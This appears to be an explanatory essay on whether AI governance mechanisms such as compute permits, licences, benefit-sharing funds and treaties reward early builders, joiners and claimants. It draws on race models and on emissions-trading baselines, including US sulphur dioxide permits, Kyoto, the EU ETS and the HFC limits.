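# Do AI governance mechanisms reward early arrival?

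## What arriving early means and how to measure its reward

AI governance covers the laws, institutions and informal norms through which governments, companies and international bodies try to steer how artificial intelligence develops. Much of it concerns safety, but some of it allocates scarce things, such as advanced chips, approval to release a model, a share of the money AI earns, or a vote in a new organisation. The rules for allocating them often give more to the parties that arrived first, as they do in fishing and radio.

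Rule-makers sometimes reward early arrival on purpose, as when the founders of an organisation keep a permanent seat for themselves. Often the reward is a side effect. A government that shares out rights in proportion to present use rewards everyone who started early, even if its rule never mentions dates.

### Three ways of being early

An early builder already owns what a rule governs when the rule is introduced. Suppose a town introduces parking permits and gives each household one for every car it owned last year. A household that had three cars gets three permits, while neighbours who had one car and planned to buy a second in the spring get one. In AI, the early builders are the states and companies that already have chips, data centres or trained models.

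An early joiner is one that signs up before others, regardless of what it owns. For example, a new tennis club might waive the entrance fee for its first fifty members without checking whether they can play.

An early claimant is the first to file a claim to a particular thing. On a town's waiting list for garden plots, someone who applied in March ranks ahead of someone who applied in April, even if neither has prepared to garden.

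A state that develops AI early may still be late to join agreements governing it. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, opened the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* for signature on 5 September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database lists Andorra and San Marino among the ten parties that signed that day. Canada and Japan, which have far larger AI industries, signed five months later. Andorra therefore joined early, even though it is a very late builder of AI by any count of chips or models.

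Distinguishing the kinds of early arrival matters because rewarding each one encourages different behaviour. A reward for building early can make parties build faster, and a reward for joining early can bring them into an agreement, though the conditions for each take some working out. A reward for claiming early encourages people to file claims, which they can do without building anything.

### Chips, licences and permits

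Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. People count it in chips or in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. The size of a training run, the long calculation in which a model learns from data, is its total number of FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. With 10,000 such chips, the run would take 116 days at full speed, and somewhat longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. The number of chips doesn't determine the amount of compute, since 100,000 new chips provide far more than 100,000 old ones.

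Compute is one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. The other two are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names four properties that make chips easier to govern. Outsiders can detect large-scale training because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply chips. Officials can measure and verify quantities of chips. A few firms dominate key steps of chip production.

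For early arrival, measurement matters most, because nobody can allocate rights by past use unless someone recorded it. Chips leave a kind of record that ideas do not, though an imperfect one. Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic progress among the limits of compute governance, since better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips. They also warn that controls give parties reasons to divert chips or evade the rules.

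A licence is permission from an authority to do a particular thing, such as export certain chips to a certain buyer or release a model, usually with conditions attached. A permit is a right to use or emit a set amount of something that is under a cap, and its holder may be able to sell it. An authority can issue more licences without withdrawing earlier ones, so an early licensee tends to gain through lighter conditions or a shorter wait. Permits add up to the cap, so each one given free to an early party is one that a later party must buy or do without.

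### How a state joins a treaty

A state usually consents to a treaty in steps. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind the state. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, signing expresses willingness to continue the process and obliges the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies, and the interval between the two steps gives it time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. For more routine agreements, signature alone may be enough to bind the state. The treaty glossary of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, calls this a "definitive signature".

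A state that did not sign a treaty can still join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Accession is possible only where the treaty provides for it or where the states already involved agree, so early members can have a say over who joins later even when the treaty gives founders no privileges.

The treaty then has to enter into force, which is when it starts to bind the states that have consented. Negotiators commonly require a fixed number of consents. If they specify nothing, the presumption, according to WIPO's glossary, is that every negotiating state must consent. The AI convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, according to the Council. Three months must then pass, and the convention enters into force on the first day of the following month. By late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatures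 and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so at least four more signatories have to ratify, including at least three member states. If all four did so on 15 December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

A state has several dates of arrival, and a rule that rewards early joiners must specify which one counts. A founding member is a state that signs an agreement at its creation or by a stated deadline. In the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and hosts, 29 states became founding members simply by signing in July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Under such a rule, a state can become a founding member before it is bound by many obligations.

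### Changing only the date

To measure how much a rule rewards arriving early, we can compare two hypothetical parties with the same population, wealth, needs and plans. One builds, joins or files before the date that matters, and the other does the same after it. The comparison covers everything they receive and owe. The early-arrival advantage is whatever the early party gets under the rule, because of its date, that the later party does not.

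In an invented case, country A opens a data centre with 100,000 chips in 2027, and country B opens an identical one in 2029. In 2028, governments agree to cap the number of AI chips in the world, give free permits for chips already running, and set up a council to manage the scheme. Country A signs at the start, and country B joins a year later. Permits trade at $1,000 per chip per year.

| | Country A | Country B | What becomes of the gap |
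|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 100,000 free permits | No free permits | Lasts, unless the governments phase out free permits |
| Price | Pays nothing | Pays $100 million a year | Rises and falls with the permit price |
| Obligations | Exempt from a new security standard until 2033 | Must meet the standard from its first day | Fades, and ends in 2033 |
| Votes | Permanent council seat | Stands for election to a seat | Lasts until members amend the treaty |

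The share and price rows show the same gap, the first in permits and the second in money, so adding them would count the advantage twice.

The value of a gap depends heavily on how long it lasts. At a 5% discount rate, the $100 million a year is worth 100/0.05, or $2 billion, today if the privilege is permanent. If country A's free permits shrink each year by a tenth of the original amount and run out after ten years, the privilege is worth about $456 million. If it is permanent on paper, but each year there is a one-in-five chance that the members abolish it permanently before the bill falls due, its expected value is 100 × 0.8/(1.05 − 0.8), or $320 million. A country that expects renegotiation should therefore spend much less on arriving early than it would if it expected the rule to last as written.

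The two countries in the comparison should have the same characteristics and goals, but their chip holdings in 2028 should depend on when each started. If both had to hold the same number of chips that year, the comparison would show no advantage from starting early, because a rule that counts chips in 2028 treats equal holdings equally.

An advantage of size can also be mistaken for a reward for arriving early. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that large companies had read the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing advanced models, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Nobody has tested whether an equally large company founded next year could see the framework on request. If it could, size explains the gap; if not, arriving early explains part of it.

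The sum should exclude the customers and experience that an early builder would have without any rule, because those rewards come from the market. The advantage can also be negative, since a state that ratifies promptly may take on duties years before an otherwise identical state that ratifies later.

### What is law in December 2026

Four kinds of AI mechanism could reward early arrival: compute allocation, licences, benefit-sharing funds and international agreements. Their legal standing differs widely.

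Existing law allocates compute mainly through export controls. Since November 2023 the United States has required a licence for sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China. In May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that this requirement applies even when the buyer operates in another country (Quartz, 2026). In January 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had committed to reviewing applications for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, provided that exporters meet security requirements (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). A worldwide cap on compute, allocated through permits or national quotas, is only a proposal.

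Licences for AI models are harder to classify. Since 2023, China has required providers of some public generative AI services to register and undergo a security assessment. In the United States, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements, according to Alston Privacy's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The administration finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Yet Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The framework may be voluntary in law but work like licensing for companies, and outsiders can't easily check while the text stays secret.

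Three bills before Congress would let the government block dangerous models, but none has passed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime that requires approval before release. Another, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft that would have government evaluators test models inside the companies. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, so a model released in the seventeenth month would not have to meet the safety standards on release, while an identical model released in the nineteenth month would.

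American states have gone further in passing laws, though they have not created licences. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California passed its law in 2025, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the state's choices in implementing it will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

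Benefit-sharing funds would pay part of the income from AI to people or countries that did not build it. International funds of this kind are still proposals, and their closest legal precedent is the regime for deep-seabed minerals.

International agreements on AI, such as the Council of Europe convention and the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization, exist as signed texts waiting for ratifications. In November, China became the first of 38 founding members to approve the latter, EconoTimes reported in *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, thinks binding coordination is close to impossible under current conditions. It argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model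 weights. In its view, a durable system may come only after a crisis. The bills in Congress suggest that American reluctance to regulate at home is already softening, but the argument about timing still holds. Governments that write rules after a crisis will do so when a great many chips are already installed, and will have to decide what the chips' owners may keep.

### Two rival views

On one view, early rewards start a race. If governments will allocate permits by how many chips each country has running on some future date, each country has a reason to install as many as it can before then, including chips it would not otherwise have bought. Talk of a cap then speeds up the building the cap is meant to limit.

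The opposing view is that no state will join first without an early reward. The first state to accept limits on AI is at a disadvantage while its rivals carry on, so each state does better as a hold-out, a party that waits in the hope of better terms. A founder's seat or a larger share gives a state a reason to go first.

These can both be true, since one is mostly about builders and the other about joiners. They conflict when a single offer rewards both. Suppose governments promise to grandfather the chips of every state that signs by 2028, giving those chips rights because they existed before the rule. The promise might well bring in the states with the most chips, without which the agreement would fail, but it would also give them a reason to build more before they sign.

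Evidence of a race would be building that speeds up by more than the market explains between a rule's announcement and its cut-off date, which separates early parties from the rest. This is hard to see in AI because the market already drives so much building. Chatham House cites an industry estimate of $527 billion for the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, and describes the United States and China as already competing for a decisive strategic lead. Country A's $100 million a year would be too small to detect against spending on that scale.

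The evidence on joining is a little easier to interpret. The Council of Europe convention offers no chips or money, yet ten parties signed it on the first day, so states will evidently sign without a material reward. More than two years later, only one party had ratified it. We would expect this under the second view, but slow parliaments would produce the same result, as would the change of government in Washington four months after the United States signed.

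## When an early reward causes a race and when it brings parties in

A short sum shows how strong a reason parties have to build ahead of a rule that shares out permits by past use.

### What one more unit of use is worth

Suppose governments plan to issue A permits a year, each covering one unit of use, and to divide them in proportion to each party's use during a baseline period. A party that used h of the H total units in that period has a share s = h/H and would receive A × h/H permits a year.

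One more unit in the baseline period raises the party's own record, but it also raises the total. The net effect is about A × (1 − s)/H extra permits a year. Each permit is worth a price p, the scheme runs for T years, and there is a probability q that governments adopt it at all. The expected gain from the extra unit is therefore

q × p × T × A × (1 − s)/H

In an invented case, the recorded total is 100 units, and a scheme with a one-in-four chance of adoption would allocate 80 permits a year for four years, at a permit price of $5,000 a year. For a party with a 20% share, one more unit would bring 0.64 permits a year, worth $12,800 over four years. Given the one-in-four chance of adoption, the expected value of that unit is $3,200. For a party with a 2% share, it is $3,920.

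The smaller party gains more from an extra unit because it owns fewer of the existing units, which all earn slightly less when one is added. If the total stayed at 100, each unit would earn 0.8 permits. The large party owns a fifth of the existing units, while the small party owns a fiftieth. A party responsible for all recorded use would gain nothing by using more, since it would get every permit anyway.

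The gain is also the largest loss a party will accept on a unit it wouldn't otherwise have wanted. Suppose the 100 units belong to five equal parties and would be profitable without any rule, but any further unit would lose $2,000. Each party adds units while the expected gain exceeds $2,000. That gain shrinks as the total grows and reaches $2,000 at 160 units. Each party then has 32 units instead of 20, which is still a fifth of the total, so it receives the same 16 permits it would have received without the additions. Together the parties lose $120,000 on the 60 extra units.

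Economists know this problem from fisheries and common pastures. Lueck and Miceli (2004), in *Property Rights and Property Law*, model users who take from an unowned resource in proportion to their effort. If there are very many identical users, their effort uses up the resource's entire value. If costs differ, users with lower costs keep part of that value.

### The same parties under five rules

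Small changes in the rule remove the incentive or move it elsewhere. The table compares the two parties under five rules, with the same 80 permits and price. The equal-division case assumes ten parties of varying size.

| Rule | Free permits a year (20% party / 2% party) | Gain from one more unit (20% party / 2% party) |
|---|---|---|
| Past use, baseline still to come | 16 / 1.6 | $3,200 / $3,920 |
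| Past use, baseline already over | 16 / 1.6 | $0 / $0 |
| Last year's use, updated every year | 16 / 1.6 at the start | $3,200 / $3,920 for use in the year before the start |
| Auction | 0 / 0 | $0 / $0 |
| Equal division | 8 / 8 | $0 / $0 |

Once the baseline period is over, nothing a party does can change h or H. The other terms still determine how much each party receives, so early builders keep their whole advantage, but that advantage no longer gives them a reason to build. The first two rules allocate the same permits and differ only in whether parties can still act on the rule.

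This works only if parties believe the cut-off date will hold. Suppose they see a 10% chance that governments will move the baseline forward to include the current year. An extra unit is then worth a tenth of its old value, or $320 to the larger party. That belief can be hard to sustain, because parties that have built a lot since the cut-off date will lobby to move it. The date also has to fall before parties began to expect the rule, or they will already have built extra units to benefit from it.

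In the table's rolling-rule row, q is 1 because governments are assumed to have adopted the scheme, and T is 1 because each year's use earns permits only for the following year. The row's two figures match those in the first row only because a one-in-four chance of four years of permits is worth the same as one certain year. But under the rolling rule the incentive recurs every year. Once the cap binds, a party can add use only by buying a permit from someone else, so the extra value raises the permit price. Newcomers do better than under a fixed baseline, because a year of buying permits gives them their own record of use.

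An auction ignores past use, so every term in the formula that depends on it disappears, and early and late builders pay the same price. Equal division also ignores past use, but each party's share depends on the number of parties. If one of the ten parties split in two, its halves would together receive about 14.5 permits instead of 8. States can't easily do this, but companies can, by registering subsidiaries.

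### Racing for first possession

Permits can be divided among many parties in proportion to what each has done, while a plot of land or an orbital slot usually goes entirely to whoever gets there first. The race for it can waste even more.

Haddock, in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, gives an example based on work by the economist Yoram Barzel. A farmer's labour and equipment earn 200 a year in the East. On an empty plot in the West, their earnings would rise by 10 a year and reach 200 in year t, so the best time to move is year t. But whoever occupies the plot first keeps it permanently, so a farmer will move a year early and lose 10 to secure the later earnings. Another farmer will then move two years early, and the race continues. At a discount rate of 10%, someone settles the plot in year t − 10.

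Valued in year t, the future surplus from the plot is 1,100. The losses from the ten early years, with interest, are also 1,100, so the winner of the race is no better off than if it had stayed in the East.

Haddock prefers to have the state claim the land and auction it. Bidders then pay the 1,100 to the state instead of wasting it on a race, and nobody gains by moving early. An auction is impractical where nobody can describe the asset in advance, as with inventions, so there Haddock accepts first possession with a time limit, as in patents. The limit reduces the reward. If the title to the plot expired ten years after year t, the surplus would be worth about 290, and farmers would move five years early instead of ten.

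He also distinguishes old titles from new ones. Courts have good reason to enforce a title that someone won in a wasteful race long ago, because the waste can't be undone and secure owners invest more. But promising new titles on the same terms starts another race. The same reasoning favours a baseline period that has already ended, though people may take generosity towards old claims as a sign of how governments will treat later ones.

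Actual races probably waste less than this. Lueck and Miceli point out that a claimant with lower costs than its rivals needs to arrive only just before the next-best one, and keeps the difference. If everyone knows who has the lowest costs, the others may not race at all. Economists disagree about the best-known historical case, the farms the United States gave settlers under the Homestead Act of 1862. Anderson and Hill's *The Race for Property Rights* (1990) criticised the policy for causing a wasteful race, while Douglas Allen argued in 1991 that the waste was small.

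More recent work on Oklahoma, where the government opened land to settlers at set times, gives some support to both sides. *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* uses records of more than 73,000 claims and finds that people raced faster where the land was better or racing was easier, as Barzel's theory predicts. But *How many rushed during the Oklahoma land openings* (2020) finds that historical accounts greatly exaggerate how many people took part.

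### Racing to build AI

In AI, the reward for arriving first may be the technology itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its precaution, and the highest score wins. The winner's precaution level is the probability that its AI works safely. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

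A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, teams don't care who wins.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n), where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. The probability is zero if μ is at least e × n. With μ and enmity both at 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk with two teams disappears. Information about capabilities increases the risk. With two teams and enmity at 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's.

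These numbers depend on the strong assumptions that there is one race with one winner, that precautions always slow a team down, and that teams cannot spend more to improve their capability. The model is useful here mainly for what it suggests about e. A rule that gives the first developer extra rights makes losing worse and so raises e, while a guaranteed share for the losers lowers it.

RAND, an American research organisation, has published a model that deals with the decision to speed up. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider two identical countries trying to build AGI, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one. If only one accelerates, the other has a probability x, below one half, of still getting there first.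 If either accelerates, both bear a cost c from the greater risk. Accelerating against a cautious rival pays when

(0.5 − x) × (value of being first − value of being second) > c

Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second 40, x is 0.3, and the shared cost is 10. The left side is 12, so each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. Both end up with 60, when they could each have had 70 by staying cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the shared cost were 15, each country would accelerate only if it expected the other to. This would be a coordination problem, which trust and monitoring can solve.

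Rules about early arrival can move countries from one situation to the other. If a benefit-sharing agreement raised the value of being second from 40 to 60, the left side would fall to 8, and the countries could settle on caution even with a cost of 10. A founder's privilege for the first developer would raise the left side.

Abraham and colleagues also let the game repeat until AGI arrives, with some return from ordinary progress each round. In the dilemma above, if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, a country facing a cautious rival needs to earn only about 0.22 more per round from caution than from accelerating to stay cautious. If the chance is 50%, it needs 2 more. Agreement is therefore easier while AGI seems far off. However, companies currently earn more by moving fast, so the extra return from caution may well be negative. Countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently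 if the other side accelerates, but only if they can detect it. The model leaves out companies, disagreement about the risks, and any advantage from coming second, all of which the paper lists as limits.

### Joining now or later

A state deciding whether to join an agreement faces a different calculation. Let F be how much better a founder's terms are than the terms a later joiner would get, and f the chance that the agreement forms. Let M be the benefits the state receives from membership in the meantime, less the cost of its duties, and W the value of waiting. The state joins now if

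f × F + M > W

Suppose a state would gain an extra $100 million from founder's terms if an agreement forms, the chance of that is 60%, and the early duties outweigh the early benefits by $10 million. Joining now is worth $50 million. If waiting offers a one-in-four chance of a $240 million concession, it is worth $60 million, and the state waits. If the chance of formation rises to 80%, joining now is worth $70 million, and the state signs.

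Whether an agreement forms depends on how many parties sign, so expectations about its success can be self-fulfilling. Even a generous privilege for founders is worth very little if nobody expects the agreement to succeed.

Even a successful agreement has trouble keeping its members if outsiders share the benefits. Barrett (1994) studied environmental agreements that have to enforce themselves because no higher authority can make a state join or stay. He found that they achieve little when many countries share the resource. A text published by FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, works through one of his examples, in which ten identical countries each pay to cut pollution and all ten benefit from every cut. Members choose the cuts that are best for the members as a group, while each outsider chooses the cuts that are best for itself.

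| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 7 | 11,000 | 20,600 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – |

Only three of the ten countries stay in the agreement. A member of a four-country agreement gets 5,600 but would get 6,200 by leaving. A member of a ten-country agreement gets 20,000 but would get 32,600 by leaving. Together the ten countries earn 57,200 with three members, compared with 38,000 with no agreement and 200,000 with full cooperation. Limits on dangerous AI training would create much the same incentives, since a state that keeps training is also safer when others stop.

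The number three depends on the example. *A Theory of International Co-operation* shows that for some problems even three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation. For others, about 200 countries can sustain it, but only when the gains from cooperation are small.

Many treaties take effect only after a fixed number of countries consent, and this minimum-participation clause can make signing the better choice. If the clause in the example requires all ten countries, each one is pivotal, meaning that its decision settles whether the agreement exists. A country that refuses then gets 3,800, because there is no agreement, rather than the 32,600 it would get as the only outsider, so it does better to sign.

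With a threshold of seven, the agreement fails if any of the seven members leaves, so none has a reason to leave. But the three outsiders get 20,600 each, nearly twice as much as each member, so every country would rather be an outsider. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* finds that when countries differ, the rule they choose can let at least one country with bargaining power stay out and benefit.

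*Ratification quotas in international agreements* (Kohnz, 2006) shows that a higher ratification threshold means lower emissions if the agreement takes effect, but a greater chance that it never does. If each of ten governments has an independent 95% chance of getting a treaty through its parliament, a treaty that needs all ten has only about a 60% chance of taking effect, while one that needs seven has a more than 99% chance.

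The other weakness is credibility. If one country refuses to sign the ten-country agreement, the remaining nine would each get 16,600 by going ahead without it, compared with 3,800 if they gave up, so they will be tempted to waive the clause. A country that thinks they are more than about 56% likely to do so does better by refusing to sign. Barrett raises a related problem with threats to punish defectors for ever, since the punishers also lose and would soon want to renegotiate.

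Early rewards could replace the threat, but they would have to be large. To keep the fourth member in, the agreement must offer it 600 more than the table shows. The tenth needs 12,600 more. Members can't solve this by paying one another, since what one gains another loses. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that when an agreement has to enforce itself, compensating payments alone barely change how much cooperation it can sustain. He gives more weight to measures such as trade sanctions on outsiders, which can make each state want to join if enough others do. Founder's terms work best when they offer something outsiders can't have, such as access to chips or a vote. If later joiners bear the cost of these terms, joining late becomes less attractive, and the agreement may stop growing once its founders have signed.

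Governments could offer to grandfather the chips of every state that signs by 2028 without rewarding building, if they use two dates. They could count only chips installed before they announced the offer, and give rights for those chips only to states that sign by 2028. A state would then gain rights by signing, but building more chips first would not add to them. States with few chips would still gain little from the offer and would need another reason to join.

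### Uncertain rules, status and parties that would build anyway

Keeping the baseline year secret does little to discourage parties from buying durable equipment ahead of a rule. Suppose parties think each of the next five years is equally likely to become the baseline. A chip that runs for only one of those years earns a fifth of $3,200, or $640, on average. But a chip bought now that runs for all five earns the full amount, whichever year governments pick. Building ahead may also encourage more building, because more chips competing for the same permits push up the permit price.

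Uncertainty does more to discourage joining, because a state that waits can see how the agreement turns out. Economists find that delay is valuable for the same reason when an investment is hard to reverse. Steg and Thijssen note that competition to be first sharply reduces that value. A deadline for founding members has a similar effect, because a state that waits past it loses the benefits of founding membership.

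Some rewards have no market price. A rule that gave votes in proportion to computing power could set off a race, just as permits could, but the size of the race would be guesswork because nobody could say how much a vote is worth. The title of founding member is easier to grant. It can attract signatures, as it seems to have done for the World AI Cooperation Organization, but it carries less prestige when many states share it. Prestige also weakens the case for sharing benefits to slow a race, because a share of the revenue does little to satisfy a government that mainly wants to be first.

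The formula also overstates the response when parties would have built anyway. The rule affects only units that would lose money without it, and lose less than the expected gain. At a permit price of $1,000 per chip per year, with the other numbers unchanged, the 20% party gains $640 per chip, a small fraction of what an advanced AI chip costs. A better place to look for the effect is emissions trading, where some firms raised their recorded use.

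The effect of an early reward also depends on chip supply. If manufacturers are already selling every chip they can make, a coming rule cannot add many to the total. Buyers compete harder for the same chips, and much of the value of the future permits goes to chip makers through higher prices. Each chip a party buys would otherwise have counted toward someone else's record, so there is no dilution, and the gain in the original example is the same $4,000 per unit for large and small parties. The waste is small, but early builders still collect their permits.

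Founder's terms can be wasted in the same way on states that would have signed without them. Governments would like to save the reward for states whose decision it would change, but a state that already intends to sign has good reason to look undecided, and some states have gained by waiting.

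## Shares based on past use: emissions baselines

Since 1990, governments have shared out several kinds of pollution rights based on past use. In some schemes, the baseline period had ended before governments agreed on the rule, so nobody could increase their recorded use. But for the limits on HFCs, the gases that cool most modern air conditioners, developing countries knew the baseline years more than three years before they began.

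| Scheme | Baseline years | Rule agreed | Could parties still change their record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sulphur dioxide permits | 1985–1987 | 1990 | No |
| Kyoto Protocol | 1990 for most countries | 1997 | No |
| EU Emissions Trading System, first phase | Varied by country, mostly within 1998–2003 | 2003 | Barely |
| HFC limits, most rich countries | 2011–2013 | 2016 | No |
| HFC limits, most developing countries | 2020–2022 | 2016 | Yes |
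| HFC limits, ten hot countries | 2024–2026 | 2016 | Yes |

### Sulphur dioxide in the United States

Coal-burning power plants release sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. In 1990 Congress capped these emissions at about 9 million tons a year from 2000, with a first stage starting in 1995. It gave utilities nearly all the permits free, with an expected value of about $5 billion a year. In *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*, Joskow and Schmalensee used government records on 3,842 generating units to work out who gained. Schmalensee had helped prepare the administration's proposals.

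A plant's permits depended on how much fuel it had burned and on a standard emission rate. The U.S. Code's *Acid Deposition Control* subchapter defines the baseline as average fuel use from 1985 to 1987, based on Department of Energy records. In the first stage, which covered the 261 dirtiest generating units, officials multiplied the baseline by 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu), a measure of the fuel's heat. In the second stage, which covered nearly all fossil-fuel plants, the basic rate was 1.2 pounds, or the plant's own 1985 rate if that was lower. An old coal plant that burned 40 trillion Btu of fuel and emitted 100,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year would get about 50,000 permits a year in the first stage and 24,000 in the second.

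Plants that were running by 1985 got more free permits than identical plants that opened later. Suppose a coal plant burns 10 trillion units a year and emits 0.3 pounds per million units, although its legal limit is 0.6. If it opened by 1985, the basic second-stage formula gives it 3,600 permits a year. If it was still under construction in 1990, it gets 1,500. At about $550 a permit, the price implied by the $5 billion forecast, the 2,100 extra permits are worth almost $1.2 million a year. Plants planned after that would get no free permits.

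Nobody burned extra coal to earn permits, because the baseline ended in 1987 and the administration did not announce its plan until June 1989. Utilities and their representatives fought over the formula instead, and the second stage had about 30 allocation provisions. One of them applied only to Florida, because it required a state to have grown in population by more than 25% since 1980 and to have more than 30 million kilowatts of generating capacity.

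### Kyoto and the Soviet surplus

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave each industrialised country a limit on its total emissions from 2008 to 2012. The limit was five times a negotiated percentage of the country's emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The EU accepted 92%, Japan 94%, and Russia and Ukraine 100%. A country that emitted less than its limit could sell the difference.

In 1990 Russia and Ukraine were still part of the Soviet Union. After it broke up, factories closed, and emissions fell by about a third in Russia and by more than half in Ukraine. Russia reported about 3.3 billion tonnes for 1990, which gave it a limit of about 16.6 billion tonnes for the five years. It emitted about 11 billion, so it had more than 5 billion to spare, and Ukraine had about 2.6 billion. Critics called these surplus permits "hot air", because a buyer could use them to emit more without the seller cutting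 its own emissions. If negotiators had counted 1997 emissions instead, Russia's limit would have been about a third lower.

Neither country could change its 1990 emissions, but negotiators already knew about the collapse when they agreed on the targets. Once a baseline period is over, parties compete over which past years should count. Several ex-communist countries won the right to use years before their economies shrank, such as 1988 for Poland and the average of 1985 to 1987 for Hungary. The 1990 baseline also suited the EU, because emissions fell afterwards as Germany closed East German factories and Britain switched from coal to gas. Australia won a clause that let it add emissions from clearing forests to its 1990 figure, and land clearing had already fallen steeply by 1997.

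The surplus was worth far less than its size suggests. The United States, which would have been the largest buyer, abandoned the treaty in 2001. Ukraine sold some permits to Japan, but many governments refused to buy surplus permits. In 2012 negotiators agreed that in the next period a country would lose any permits above its average emissions in 2008 to 2010. Russia took no target for that period.

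### Free permits in Europe

The EU Emissions Trading System began in 2005 and covered about 2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from power stations and heavy industry. In the first phase, which ran until 2007, national governments had to give away at least 95% of the permits. Most of them based each firm's share on its emissions over a few recent years. By the time the EU adopted the law in October 2003, firms had little chance to raise their baselines by emitting more. They could still influence the figures, because governments had no verified emissions data and had to ask the firms.

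Ellerman and Buchner (2008), in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, compared permits with verified emissions at each site and found that emissions in 2005 and 2006 were about 3% below the number of permits. When the first figures came out in 2006, the permit price fell from about €30 to half that within weeks. Ellerman and Buchner estimated that firms had cut emissions by 50 to 100 million tonnes a year, so real cuts could account for the whole surplus of about 60 million tonnes a year. Governments had also expected more growth than they got, so the surplus does not prove that firms had exaggerated.

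Power companies gained even where there was no surplus. Suppose a coal plant emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour and a permit costs €20. Each megawatt-hour uses up permits that the company could have sold for €18, so it adds €18 to its asking price, even though it got the permits free. Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006), in *CO2 Cost Pass-Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector*, estimated that companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed on 60% to 100% of the permit price. At 80%, this plant would earn an extra €14.40 per megawatt-hour. Nuclear and hydroelectric plants held no permits but also gained from higher electricity prices, and they would have gained even if the permits had been auctioned.

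From 2013 most power companies had to buy their permits at auction. Manufacturers still got free permits, but through benchmarking, which based a factory's share on its past output and a standard emissions rate drawn from the cleanest 10% of plants. This removed most of the reward for having emitted more per unit of output, but factories that had produced more still got more permits.

Benchmarking also came with a new rule that firms could exploit. A factory whose output fell below half its historical level would lose half its free permits the next year. Branger, Ponssard, Sartor and Sato (2015), in *EU ETS, Free Allocations, and Activity Level Thresholds*, studied 246 plants that make clinker, the main ingredient of cement, at a time when demand was weak. They estimated that in 2012 the plants made 5.8 million tonnes more than they otherwise would have, about 5% of EU output, to stay above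 the thresholds. Output clustered just above half of the historical level, which is hard to explain by other causes.

### HFCs: a baseline that parties could see coming

HFCs replaced gases that damaged the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In October 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, agreed in Kigali to reduce them. Rich countries had to cut from a baseline period that had already ended, while most developing countries got a later one. *《2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）》编制说明*, an explanatory note on China's draft quota plan from its Ministry of Ecology and Environment, defines the later baseline as average HFC use in 2020 to 2022, measured by warming effect, plus 65% of the country's baseline for HCFCs, the older gases that HFCs were replacing. These countries froze HFCs at that level in 2024 and must cut them by 10% in 2029 and 80% by 2045. A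 separate baseline for production is calculated the same way.

A developing country that used more HFCs in the baseline years raised its own limit without lowering anyone else's. This made the incentive to increase use stronger than in the previous section's calculation, where parties competed for a fixed total. The treaty also defines use as production plus imports minus exports, so gas that a trader stockpiles is included.

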